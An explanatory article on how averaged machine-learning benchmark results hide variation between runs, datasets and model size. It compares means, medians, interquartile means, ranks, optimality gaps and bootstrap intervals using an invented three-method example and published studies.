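# How averaged benchmark results hide trade-offs in machine learning, and how to report the full distribution instead

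## What a benchmark measures and how many runs become one number

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare methods they would otherwise test on different data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) defines it as one or more datasets and a metric that together represent a task or ability, and that a research community has adopted as its common framework. The metric is a rule for turning a method's output into a number, and in this definition it summarises performance "as a single number or score". Later reviews still build on this definition. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, widens it to include tests that involve people but keeps the single number.

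To get that number, a researcher trains a method (the algorithm or model under evaluation) on one part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, which produces a score. A run is one such pass with one method, one dataset and one random seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In deep learning it affects, among other things, the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed usually changes the score, so Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, treat performance as a distribution. They repeated each of 186 experiments with 100 different seeds and say that most studies use three to ten.

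A seed does not always fix a run completely, because graphics processors and machine-learning software can add randomness, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Some benchmarks also vary the split between training and test data from one repetition to the next, but the results are recorded the same way.

The scores form the results array, in which x(m, d, s) is the score of method m on dataset d with seed s. For example, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 methods on 24 datasets with 30 seeds, for a total of 18,000 runs. Nobody can compare methods by reading 18,000 numbers, so the scores have to be summarized.

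Each entry of the array is usually already an average over many test cases, which can hide large differences between them. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.7% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Combining the entries of the array hides the differences between entries in the same way.

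### Putting scores on a common scale

An average over datasets makes sense only if a given score means roughly the same thing on each of them, which is rarely true of raw scores. *Atari-5* (2022) lists the scores of random play and of an average human on 57 Atari video games. These are 0.05 and 12.1 in Boxing, and 719.1 and 47,388.7 in Asteroids. The raw average of the two games would effectively be half the Asteroids score.

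The usual remedy is to pick two reference scores for each dataset and rescale linearly between them:

normalised score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Atari researchers typically scale scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. On this scale, one extra game point adds 0.083 in Boxing and about 0.00002 in Asteroids.

Normalized scores depend heavily on the reference scores used. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare et al., 2012), the paper that introduced the Atari games as a test platform, first divides each score by that of a random agent. A random agent scores close to 0 in Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands, while no learning agent got above 1 in Asteroids. Using a set of 37 simple baseline agents as the reference gave more comparable scales for most games. Even then, one learning method looked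 dramatically better than the others on average, but its entire lead came from a single game, Zaxxon.

In regression, where a method predicts a quantity, a common choice is R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the method) / (sum of squared errors of always predicting the mean)

R² rescales a model's error so that a perfect fit scores 1 and predicting the mean scores 0. Anything worse than predicting the mean scores below 0, with no lower limit. *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021) illustrates the benefit of rescaling with two studies that predict depression, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other on a scale from 0 to 10. The studies' R² values can be compared, but their mean squared errors can't, because those depend on the units.

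The same score can still be harder to reach on one task than on another. Some datasets are so noisy that even the correct formula falls short of an R² of 1. Aldeia and colleagues saw this with Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxies. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) objects to score ratios partly because they treat a step from 0.80 to 0.89 as no easier than one from 0.90 to 0.99. The same objection applies to any linear rescaling.

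### Combining seeds, then datasets

Once the scores share a scale, the researcher usually averages the seeds within each dataset, and then averages the results over the datasets. With S seeds and D datasets:

mean(m, d) = [x(m, d, 1) + … + x(m, d, S)] / S

mean(m) = [mean(m, 1) + … + mean(m, D)] / D

For several of its leaderboard measures, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data in tables, averages errors over the train-test splits of each dataset before combining datasets. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same order in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. There the last step is either a mean or a median.

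Jordan and colleagues write the reduction more generally, as a weighted sum in which each dataset has its own weight and the weights add up to 1. The plain mean weights all datasets equally, so a task counts many times over if the benchmark contains many slight variants of it. For example, *RamanBench* (2026), a benchmark for the analysis of Raman spectra (measurements of the light that a substance scatters), has several datasets that are variants of the same underlying experiment.

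### An example with three methods

In an invented example, three methods search for a formula that fits data, a task known as symbolic regression. Each method runs on four datasets, D1 to D4, with five seeds. Each run produces a formula, which has an R² score and a size. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the usual measure of size, which counts every operator, variable and constant as a node, so 2 × x + 3 has five nodes.

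| Method | Nodes | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | .70 .70 .70 .70 .70 | .70 .70 .70 .70 .70 | .70 .70 .70 .70 .70 | .70 .70 .70 .70 .70 |
| B | 40 | .95 .95 .95 .95 0 | .90 .90 .90 0 .90 | .10 .10 .10 .90 .90 | .90 .90 .90 .90 .90 |
| C | 20 | .30 .30 .30 .30 .30 | .30 .30 .30 .30 .30 | .99 .99 .99 .99 .99 | .30 .30 .30 .30 .30 |

Averaging the five seeds leaves one number per dataset, and averaging those four numbers leaves one per method:

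| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.4725 |

A leaderboard that printed only the last column would show A and B tied for first place and C a long way behind.

Because every dataset has five runs, the mean of the four dataset means equals the mean of all twenty runs. The two can differ when runs are missing. Suppose that B's fifth run on D1, which scored 0, had crashed instead, and the researcher left it out. Averaging within datasets first would give B 0.7475, while pooling the nineteen remaining runs would give about 0.737. Either way, leaving out the failed run would put B ahead of A. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data-science work, uses the median of the earliest five successful runs, so a failed run doesn't affect that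 median. Dolan and Moré (2002) warned in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that leaving out every problem on which any program failed similarly biases the comparison against the most robust programs.

The choice of operation at each step matters as well. All the rows below start from the same sixty scores.

| Within each dataset | Across datasets | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
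| Mean | Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.4725 |
| Median | Mean | 0.70 | 0.7125 | 0.4725 |
| Mean | Median | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | Mean | 0.70 | 0.9125 | 0.4725 |

B's result ranges from 0.70 to 0.9125, while A's stays the same. Aldeia and colleagues use the maximum within each dataset, assuming that a user would repeat the search as often as they did and keep the best result.

Rescaling can change the order of the methods even more when the reference points come from the methods being compared. *RamanBench* gives the best method on each dataset a 1 and the median method a 0, and raises negative values to 0. Applied to the dataset means above, this rule gives B an average of 0.75, C 0.25 and A 0, because A is the median method on all four datasets. A drops from joint first to last even though no raw score has changed. If the worst method is set to 0 instead, as in *TML-Bench*, A averages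 0.745, just behind B at 0.75.

Such scores also depend on which other methods are compared, as *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes of the normalised score it reports. Adding a fourth method may change the scores of the first three. A score of 1 also does not mean that a method performs well. In the Atari game Venture, one of the agents that Bellemare and colleagues tested received a 1 for being the best of five, although all five scored far below a human player. The example uses plain R², which does not depend on the other methods. However, R² has no lower limit, so if B's failed run on D1 had scored −10 instead of 0, that one run would have lowered B's mean from 0.70 to 0.20.

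### What the mean hides

The tie between A and B at 0.70 conceals variation between runs, differences between datasets, and the size of the models.

Every run of A scores 0.70, so the mean score describes A exactly. B has the same mean score, but fifteen of its twenty runs score 0.90 or more and the other five score 0.10 or less. The mean score therefore doesn't show that someone who trains B once on D1 has about a three in four chance of getting an excellent formula and a one in four chance of getting one that is little or no better than always predicting the mean of the data.

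A method's scores also vary across datasets. B averages 0.90 on D4 but 0.42 on D3. C scores 0.99 on D3 with every seed, higher than any run of A or B, even though it looks like the method to discard. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the TabArena results and found methods like C. CatBoost, TabDPT and ModernNCA were each statistically unmatched on some datasets, although they fell behind on many others and had weak overall scores. The paper also acknowledges that averages are useful for picking a robust default, which is what many benchmark users want.

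Anyone who has the results array can recover the variation between runs and the differences between datasets that an average hides, but not model size, because the array holds only scores. B's formulas have four times as many symbols as A's, a serious drawback if the purpose is to understand the data, and no reanalysis of the scores will reveal it. The researcher has to record size, running time, energy use and cost for each run alongside the score.

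Researchers in several fields have made similar complaints. In optimization software, where benchmarks record how long each program takes to solve each problem, Dolan and Moré observed that a few of the hardest problems can dominate an average. They thought it "a gross omission" to leave out the full table when the test set is small, but conceded that tables for a large test set overwhelm the reader. In reinforcement learning, Agarwal and colleagues criticized single figures computed from a handful of runs. Researchers do so few runs largely because of the computing time required, since five runs on each of some fifty Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. In symbolic regression, Aldeia and colleagues criticized the earlier version of SRBench, the field's benchmark, for presenting its final results only as aggregates. All three papers recommend the performance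 profile, a curve that shows the spread of results.

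## Choosing a summary: what means, medians and ranks leave out

Most benchmark reports lead with one number per method, which suits readers who want a single default method. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of training control programs from recorded data. It calls the overall ranking a useful summary, even though different methods led on different groups of datasets. But the choice of number can determine which method ranks first. The table below gives eight summaries of the same sixty scores from the example.

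| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.4725 |
| Median of dataset means | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) of runs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Win rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5275 |
| Optimality gap, target 0.70 (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
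| Mean of the worst quarter of runs | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

A and B tie on two of these summaries, B wins on four, and A wins on the last two.

### The mean and the median

The mean gives every score the same weight, however extreme, so a change in one of B's twenty runs changes B's mean by a twentieth as much. One very large score can therefore outweigh all the others. Agarwal and colleagues found such a case in 2021 when they re-examined results on 55 Atari games. Two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 in James Bond, on a scale where an average human scores 1. A score of 50 in one game adds about 0.91 to a mean over 55 games, as much as human-level play in fifty of them.

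Later agents show the same pattern. In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) split the 26 games of Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark that gives each agent about two hours of play per game, into 13 where four earlier agents had done well relative to humans and 13 where those agents had done badly. Of the agents compared, the one with the best overall mean (1.46) came last on the harder half, and its mean on the easier half was 21 times as high. They propose taking the harmonic mean of the two halves' means, which stays close to the lower value. For 1 and 10, the harmonic mean is 1.82, while the ordinary mean is 5.5. However, the split depends on which earlier agents they used, and a harmonic mean stops making sense when one half averages zero or less.

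Many Atari researchers switched to the median to reduce the influence of outliers. They sort the per-game averages and take the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of games is even. In the example, B's dataset means are 0.42, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.90, so its median is 0.74. B's mean on D3 could fall to −100 without changing its median, and C's mean on D3 could fall from 0.99 to 0.31 without changing C's. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the games and keep the same median.

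The mean and the median can put the same method at opposite ends of a ranking. *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, a tutorial for the evaluma software package, includes an invented model that scores about 0.15 on three datasets and about 0.82 on five others. It ranks last of the five models by mean and first by median.

With few runs, the median is also biased, meaning that it differs on average from the one that unlimited runs would give. In the example, suppose B's five scores on each dataset are the only ones it can get, and a researcher runs one seed per dataset. The median of the four scores will be 0.90 unless at least two datasets have a bad run, which happens about 23% of the time. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the median is about 0.80, although the true median is 0.74. The mean has no such bias and averages 0.70 regardless of the number of seeds.

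Agarwal and colleagues measured this bias on Atari 100k with 100 runs per game. For the SPR agent, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 0.03, while SPR's average lead over a rival was only 0.08. The size and direction of the bias varied between agents, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean as a compromise. It pools all the runs of a method, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If x(1) ≤ … ≤ x(n) are the sorted scores and n is divisible by four:

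IQM = [x(n/4 + 1) + … + x(3n/4)] / (n/2)

The IQM resists outliers because it drops them, but it still uses half of the runs, while the median uses only one or two middle values. If an agent scores zero on nearly half the games, its IQM falls sharply. The IQM is also much less biased than the median. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected median differed by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006. Detecting a given improvement also takes fewer runs with the IQM than with the median. When scores follow a bell curve, with few extreme values, the plain mean makes better use of the runs because it doesn't discard any scores.

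The IQM has since become standard in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it alongside performance profiles. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it as the main figure for Atari 100k because games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for agents and would inflate the mean. Its appendix gives the results for each game.

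In the example, however, the IQM gives the most flattering picture of B. B's five bad runs make up exactly the lowest quarter, so the IQM discards them all. It also discards the top quarter, four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.90, which leaves ten scores of 0.90. The IQM would still be 0.90 if each of the five bad runs had scored −10. C has the opposite problem. Its five scores of 0.99 make up exactly the top quarter, so its IQM of 0.30 does not reflect the one dataset where C beats everything else. Lim and colleagues object to the IQM because on Atari it tends to remove whole games rather than the occasional freak run.

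*SUN* (2026), a paper on how learning agents explore, reports a real case like B. One version of its method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. *SUN* treats this difference as a point in favor of the IQM, which is supposed to describe typical performance. That is reasonable for someone who can train several times and keep a good run, but someone who can train only once needs to know how often the method will collapse.

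A report that gives an IQM should also state whether runs or dataset means were trimmed. For B, trimming unusual runs gives 0.90, but dropping the highest and lowest of its four dataset means gives 0.74. The evaluma tutorial applies run-level trimming to GeoBenchV2, a benchmark of 14 image models on 19 datasets about the Earth's surface. One model rises from sixth by mean to third by IQM, and another falls from fourth to seventh. The tutorial attributes these shifts to a few datasets that suit specialized models. But the means of the models ranked third to sixth differ by only 0.003, so small changes can reorder them.

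The IQM can also depend on how the quartiles are calculated, for which there are several conventions. Omi and colleagues define the IQM as the mean of all scores from the first quartile to the third, including scores equal to either. If the first quartile of twenty scores is the fifth lowest, B's is 0.10, so its three scores of 0.10 are included and its IQM is 0.73 instead of 0.90. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written graphics-processor code, avoids the problem by always removing exactly 25% of the weight at each end, counting part of a score if necessary.

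### Average rank and win rate

Ranks avoid the need for a common scale. On each dataset the best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and the researcher averages the ranks over the datasets:

average rank(m) = [rank(m, 1) + … + rank(m, D)] / D

B comes first on D1, D2 and D4 and last on D3, so its average rank is (1 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5. A comes second everywhere. C comes first on D3 and last on the others, for an average of 2.5.

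The win rate expresses the same information as a share. For each dataset, it is the fraction of the other methods that a method beats, and the researcher averages these fractions. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of ways to correct the probabilities that models output, reads it as the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen rival in a new experiment. With M methods, and with each tie counted as half a win:

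win rate = (M − average rank) / (M − 1)

The two summaries therefore always give the same order. Papers differ on ties, though. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a forecasting benchmark, counts a tie as half a win, while the formula in *CalArena* counts it as no win.

Neither summary reflects the size of a difference. B beats A by 0.06 on D1, 0.02 on D2 and 0.20 on D4, and loses by 0.28 on D3. The means tie because the gains and the loss cancel exactly, but B wins three of the four comparisons. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) criticizes average ranks for treating all rank differences as equally important. But ignoring size also makes ranks immune to the James Bond problem, since a score of 50 earns the same first place as a score of 2 if no other algorithm does better.

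Like scores normalized against the methods being compared, ranks depend on which other methods are included. Suppose three mediocre methods are added that score 0.60 on every dataset. A still comes second everywhere, but B drops from third to sixth on D3. B's average rank worsens to 2.25, behind A's 2.0, though neither method's scores have changed. A's win rate goes from 0.50 to 0.80 because it beats all three new methods, while B's stays at 0.75. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyzes a related weakness. By training a model specifically for one dataset, a developer can move it above a competitor and lower the competitor's win rate there, even though the competitor performs as well as before.

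For these two reasons, Shchur and colleagues report a skill score next to the win rate. They divide a model's error on each task by the error of a fixed simple baseline and combine the ratios with a geometric mean, so that half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another cancel out. The skill score is 1 minus this mean. It reflects the size of the differences, and adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, because an extreme enough value can distort even a geometric mean.

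### The optimality gap and the worst runs

The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. A run that reaches the target counts as 0, however far it goes beyond it:

optimality gap = average over all runs of max(target − score, 0)

In reinforcement learning the target is usually 1, which means human performance on Atari and expert performance in Omi and colleagues' study. Very high scores can't dominate the optimality gap. Agarwal and colleagues found that recent Atari agents looked better by median and IQM than by optimality gap, which suggests they had improved on games where agents were already strong and not on those below human level. Lim and colleagues object that the gap doesn't measure progress above the target.

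When no score can exceed the target, the optimality gap is the target minus the mean. R² cannot exceed 1, so with a target of 1, A and B tie again at 0.30. A lower target separates them. If an R² of 0.70 is good enough, A has no gap, while B's five bad runs give it a gap of 0.16. A report should therefore justify its target by what users need. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets when there is no natural one.

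They also suggest measuring progress on the hardest tasks by the mean of the worst quarter of runs, which the IQM leaves out. B's worst quarter averages 0.06 and A's averages 0.70, so a reader who saw this figure beside the IQM would notice B's poor runs immediately. The measure is harsh because it excludes everything a method does well, and it still can't show whether the bad runs come from one hard dataset or from unlucky seeds on several.

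### The choice of datasets as a hidden weighting

Like the plain mean, the other summaries give a task extra weight if the benchmark contains several versions of it, so whoever assembles the benchmark determines the weights by choosing what to include. If the example's benchmark contained D4 and three near-copies of it, D4's data would carry four sevenths of the weight instead of a quarter, and B's mean would rise from 0.70 to 0.79 while A's stayed at 0.70. With five copies of D3 instead, C's mean would go from last to first, at 0.73, and C would also have the best average rank, at 1.75.

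Such overlap also occurs outside *RamanBench*. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) note that two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, a benchmark for image models, use the same pictures. They also tested how much the choice of tasks affects rankings, using the scores of 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three.

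Newer studies find the same with many more datasets. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. A method other than the overall winner came first by both IQM and optimality gap in 25% of subsets with 10 datasets and 15% of those with 20. Published studies in the field have used as few as 12. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods for spotting unusual data on a pool of 690 datasets, varying the datasets, the metric, the methods' settings and the seeds. Five of the seven methods came first in more than 10% of the combinations. The selection of datasets and the methods' settings mattered far more than the seeds. The paper recommends using at least 200 datasets, which few fields have.

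Picking datasets after seeing the results can distort a comparison much more than picking them at random. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Selecting four datasets to favor each method, a typical number in the field, could make 46% of the methods look best and put 77% in the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tested a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. It beat the standard method on all twenty datasets selected for the paper.

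Leaving out a few datasets can also raise a method's score without changing any ranking. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) recalculated a published average accuracy of 83.95% over eight datasets. Leaving out the three hardest raised the average by up to 8.66 percentage points.

Selection mostly reorders methods that are already close. In Klüttermann and colleagues' study, one method never came first, and another did so in just one of 1,016 combinations. A small lead on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method is better in general, though it may still be informative about a particular kind of data. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compared methods that predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death, and found that their average ranks shifted markedly between datasets with fewer than 5,000 cases and larger ones.

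Benchmark designers can reduce the effect of near-copies by averaging related datasets first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, averages all modifications of a game before combining the games. A game with many modifications then counts no more than a game with few. In the example, averaging the four versions of D4 first would bring B's mean back to 0.70. The weights still depend on someone's decisions about which datasets are related and which to include at all. Researchers can at least state their inclusion rule and when they chose it.

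### Failed runs

All these formulas assume that every run has a score, but some runs fail. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) lists the usual causes: a method runs out of memory, exceeds the time limit, or can't complete its calculations. How the researcher handles these failures can determine which method comes out best, particularly when some methods fail more often than others.

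In the example, leaving out just one crashed run put B ahead of A. If both of B's scores of 0 come from crashes and the researcher leaves them out, B's dataset means become 0.95, 0.90, 0.42 and 0.90, and its overall mean rises from 0.70 to 0.79. Scoring each crash as 0 keeps A and B tied at 0.70. Some benchmarks give crashed runs the worst possible score, but R² has no lower limit, so the researcher would have to invent a penalty. At −10 per crash, B's mean would be −0.30. B's IQM is 0.90 in all three cases, so reporting only the IQM avoids having to choose how to score crashes, but it also hides them.

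In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) note that many benchmark papers don't report how they handled failures. One rule they examine replaces failed runs with the average of the successful ones if fewer than 20% fail, and otherwise with the score of random guessing. B fails on exactly 20% of its runs on D1 and on D2, so its mean would be 0.79 if the rule used the average at exactly 20%, and 0.70 if it used the random-guessing score.

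They then reanalyzed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival, combining four ways of handling failures with four summaries, two metrics and nine selections of datasets. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one of the 288 resulting rankings. The way failures were handled generally mattered less than the choice of metric, datasets or summary. That result comes from one study, and failures matter more when they are frequent or occur mainly with one method.

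Replacing a failed run with a baseline's score is a sensible default when users would fall back on a simple method. Shchur and colleagues do this in *fev-bench*, where the baseline repeats the values from the previous season. However, a model that would have done worse than the baseline gets a better score by crashing. Leaving failures out is defensible only if the report discloses them. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) includes a plan that excludes runs that fail to converge, but requires the researchers to report the share of failures for each method and discuss the likely reasons.

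A report should therefore state what counted as a failure, including the time and memory limits, and how many runs failed for each method on each dataset. It should also give the cause, if known, because the software may be at fault. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* mentions a method that failed at different rates in two statistics packages. The report should also state the replacement rule and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results. If another reasonable rule would change the order of the methods, as it does for A and B, the report should give the results under both rules.

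## Measuring how much results vary between runs

On D1, four of B's five runs score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0. The runs differ only in their seed, yet a researcher who ran only the fifth would have dismissed B. How much variation researchers find depends on how many runs they do and what they change between them.

### What changes from one run to the next

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) distinguishes variation due to data sampling, randomness in training, and the search for hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each training step. Coakley and Gundersen add hardware and software as sources of variation. Changing the random seed changes only some of these sources.

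| Source of variation | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes |
| Order of the training examples | Yes |
| Random alterations of the training examples | Yes |
| Split between training and test data | Only if the seed also sets the split |
| Hyperparameters | Only if the researcher repeats the search for each seed |
| Random choices in the evaluation | Only if the researcher reseeds the evaluation too |
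| Hardware and software | No |

Many researchers vary only a few sources of randomness, such as the initial weights. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that initial weights are not the largest source of variation, and recommends randomizing as many sources as possible, including the data split and the hyperparameter search. If every run uses the same split, averaging over more seeds can't remove that split's effect on the results.

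In *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) show that varying the hyperparameters can widen the spread of results between runs. They trained a reading-comprehension model 370 times with fixed hyperparameters, and the middle half of the accuracies spanned 1.2 percentage points. With randomly chosen hyperparameters, the middle half spanned 2.9 points. The median gap between neighboring published results on the same test was 1.15 points, about the same as the spread with fixed hyperparameters.

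Hardware and software affect results even when the seed stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues trained an Atari agent once with each of 100 seeds, then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores barely correlated, so publishing the seeds would not have let anyone reproduce the runs. Coakley and Gundersen made their software's calculations repeatable, so they measured only the variation that the seed controls.

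### The shape of performance distributions

Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments, 28 on image classification and 158 on time-series forecasting, such as predicting road traffic or the weather. Each consisted of 100 runs with the same data, settings and type of hardware. Their main comparisons use 122 of these experiments, 94 of them on forecasting.

They measured spread by the range (the best score minus the worst) and the standard deviation. For symmetry they used skewness, which is zero when the two sides of a distribution mirror each other. For the tails they counted outliers with a standard rule based on the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which enclose the middle half of the runs:

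lower fence = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

upper fence = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

A run beyond the fence on the worse side is a bad outlier. Because the fences depend only on a method's own results, you can compare the number of bad outliers between tasks that use different metrics.

Many of the distributions were not bell curves. A statistical test rejected the bell shape for 59 of the 94 forecasting experiments and 12 of the 28 image experiments. Most of the image results deviated only mildly, while forecasting accounted for 37 of the 39 strong deviations. Coakley and Gundersen then tested whether more than half of the distributions were non-Gaussian, and after correcting for multiple tests, they found evidence of this only for forecasting. More than half is a demanding standard, though. The first test wrongly rejects about 5% of true bell curves, so if all 28 image distributions were bell curves,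 we would expect one or two rejections instead of 12.

Forecasting models averaged 2.83 unusually bad runs per 100, and image classifiers trained from scratch averaged 1.0. If results followed a bell curve, about 0.35 runs per 100 would be outliers at each end. Unusually good runs were rarer in forecasting (0.36 per 100) than in image classification (0.86).

These counts don't show how bad the outliers were. Coakley and Gundersen report that NLinear, a very small forecasting model, had the largest number of bad outliers. But on one dataset, after ten passes through the training data, NLinear's 100 runs differed by at most 0.0008 in forecast error, around a mean of 0.392. The runs of Autoformer, a much larger model, differed by up to 0.269, around a mean of 0.511. An ordinary Autoformer run can be much further from its mean than an NLinear outlier, so outlier counts should be reported with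 the range.

Mean performance poorly predicted the range of results between runs. In forecasting, models with lower average error tended to vary less, but the correlation was only 0.42, so average error accounted for about 17% of the differences in range. In image classification, the correlation was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero. Model size had no consistent effect on the range.

Training length did affect how much results varied, but the direction differed between models. One image classifier's range across runs fell from 11 percentage points after ten passes through the data to 1.2 after 200. Autoformer's range tripled between the first pass and the tenth, and its average error also rose. A measurement of variation therefore applies only to the training length at which it was made.

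### How far a single run can mislead

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the error of relying on one run. They tested Bayesian deep learning methods, which predict a range of likely values instead of a single number, on six regression datasets. They ran each method 50 times at each training set size and compared single results with the average of all 50.

The worst highlighted cases involve MAP, a single network that predicts both a value and its uncertainty. On Seoul bicycle rental data with 100 training examples, the typical error of a single result was 93.6% of the average, and only 5.9% of single results came within 10% of the average. On robot arm data with 500 training examples, the typical error was 40.4%, and 14.0% of results came within 10%. For another method, MC Dropout, the typical error never exceeded 10% on the robot data or 20% on the bicycle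 data.

Each repetition also drew a new training set, so these figures combine variation from the seed and the training data. Changing only the seed might give smaller errors. The figures also come from the least favorable training sizes, which were not always the smallest. On the robot data, MAP's results varied most at 500 examples, although the study started at 10. Zhan and colleagues recommend concentrating repetitions where the variance is largest.

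When methods perform similarly, even modest variation between runs can change which one wins. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. He trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On nine of the benchmark's measures, each seed produced a different winner. If chance alone picked the winner, this would happen 37.5% of the time. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants from each other beyond what chance would explain. The measures agreed better when Chanin compared very different autoencoders.

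Chanin also checked the evaluation by scoring one finished autoencoder five times. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean score on the steadiest measures and 23% on one of the noisiest. On that noisy measure, two single evaluations would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable, which is nearly as large as the mean score of 0.094. This kind of noise calls for repeated evaluations or a better measure, because training more autoencoders would not fix it.

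### Why "mean ± standard deviation" misdescribes B

Papers often summarize variation as the mean plus or minus the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean:

standard deviation = √( [(x1 − mean)² + … + (xS − mean)²] / (S − 1) )

For B on D1, this gives 0.76 ± 0.42, a range from 0.34 to 1.18. The top of that range is impossible because R² can't exceed 1. Four runs scored 0.95 and one scored 0, so no run was close to the mean, and the range excludes the run that scored 0, which is the one a user should worry about.

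The standard deviation also doesn't show how many of B's runs are bad. It is 0.44 on D3, almost the same as on D1, although three of the five runs on D3 are bad and only one on D1 is. The mean and standard deviation fully describe a bell curve, but when results fall into two groups, as B's do, it's clearer to write "four runs at 0.95, one at 0" or to plot every run.

± can also stand for the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For B on D1, the standard error is 0.19. It measures how uncertain the mean is, whereas the standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary. Readers can't interpret the number after ± without knowing which of the two it is.

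### Bootstrap intervals

The mean of B's twenty runs is 0.70, but another twenty runs would probably give a different mean. To estimate how different, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which reuses the observed runs as a stand-in for new ones. For B it works as follows:

1. Draw five scores at random from B's five scores on D1, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some scores will appear more than once and others not at all. One possible draw is 0.95, 0, 0.95, 0.95, 0.
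2. Do the same separately for D2, D3 and D4.
3. Compute the summary, here the mean, from the twenty drawn scores.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting means and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining means span the 95% interval.

B's interval runs from 0.56 to 0.83. A's interval has no width because all of A's runs score 0.70. The two methods still tie at 0.70, but the intervals show that B's figure is uncertain. The same steps work for the median, the IQM or any other summary.

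The bootstrap is "stratified" because it resamples each dataset's five scores separately. The interval therefore measures only random variation between runs on these four datasets, and can't be used to predict how B would do on a fifth.

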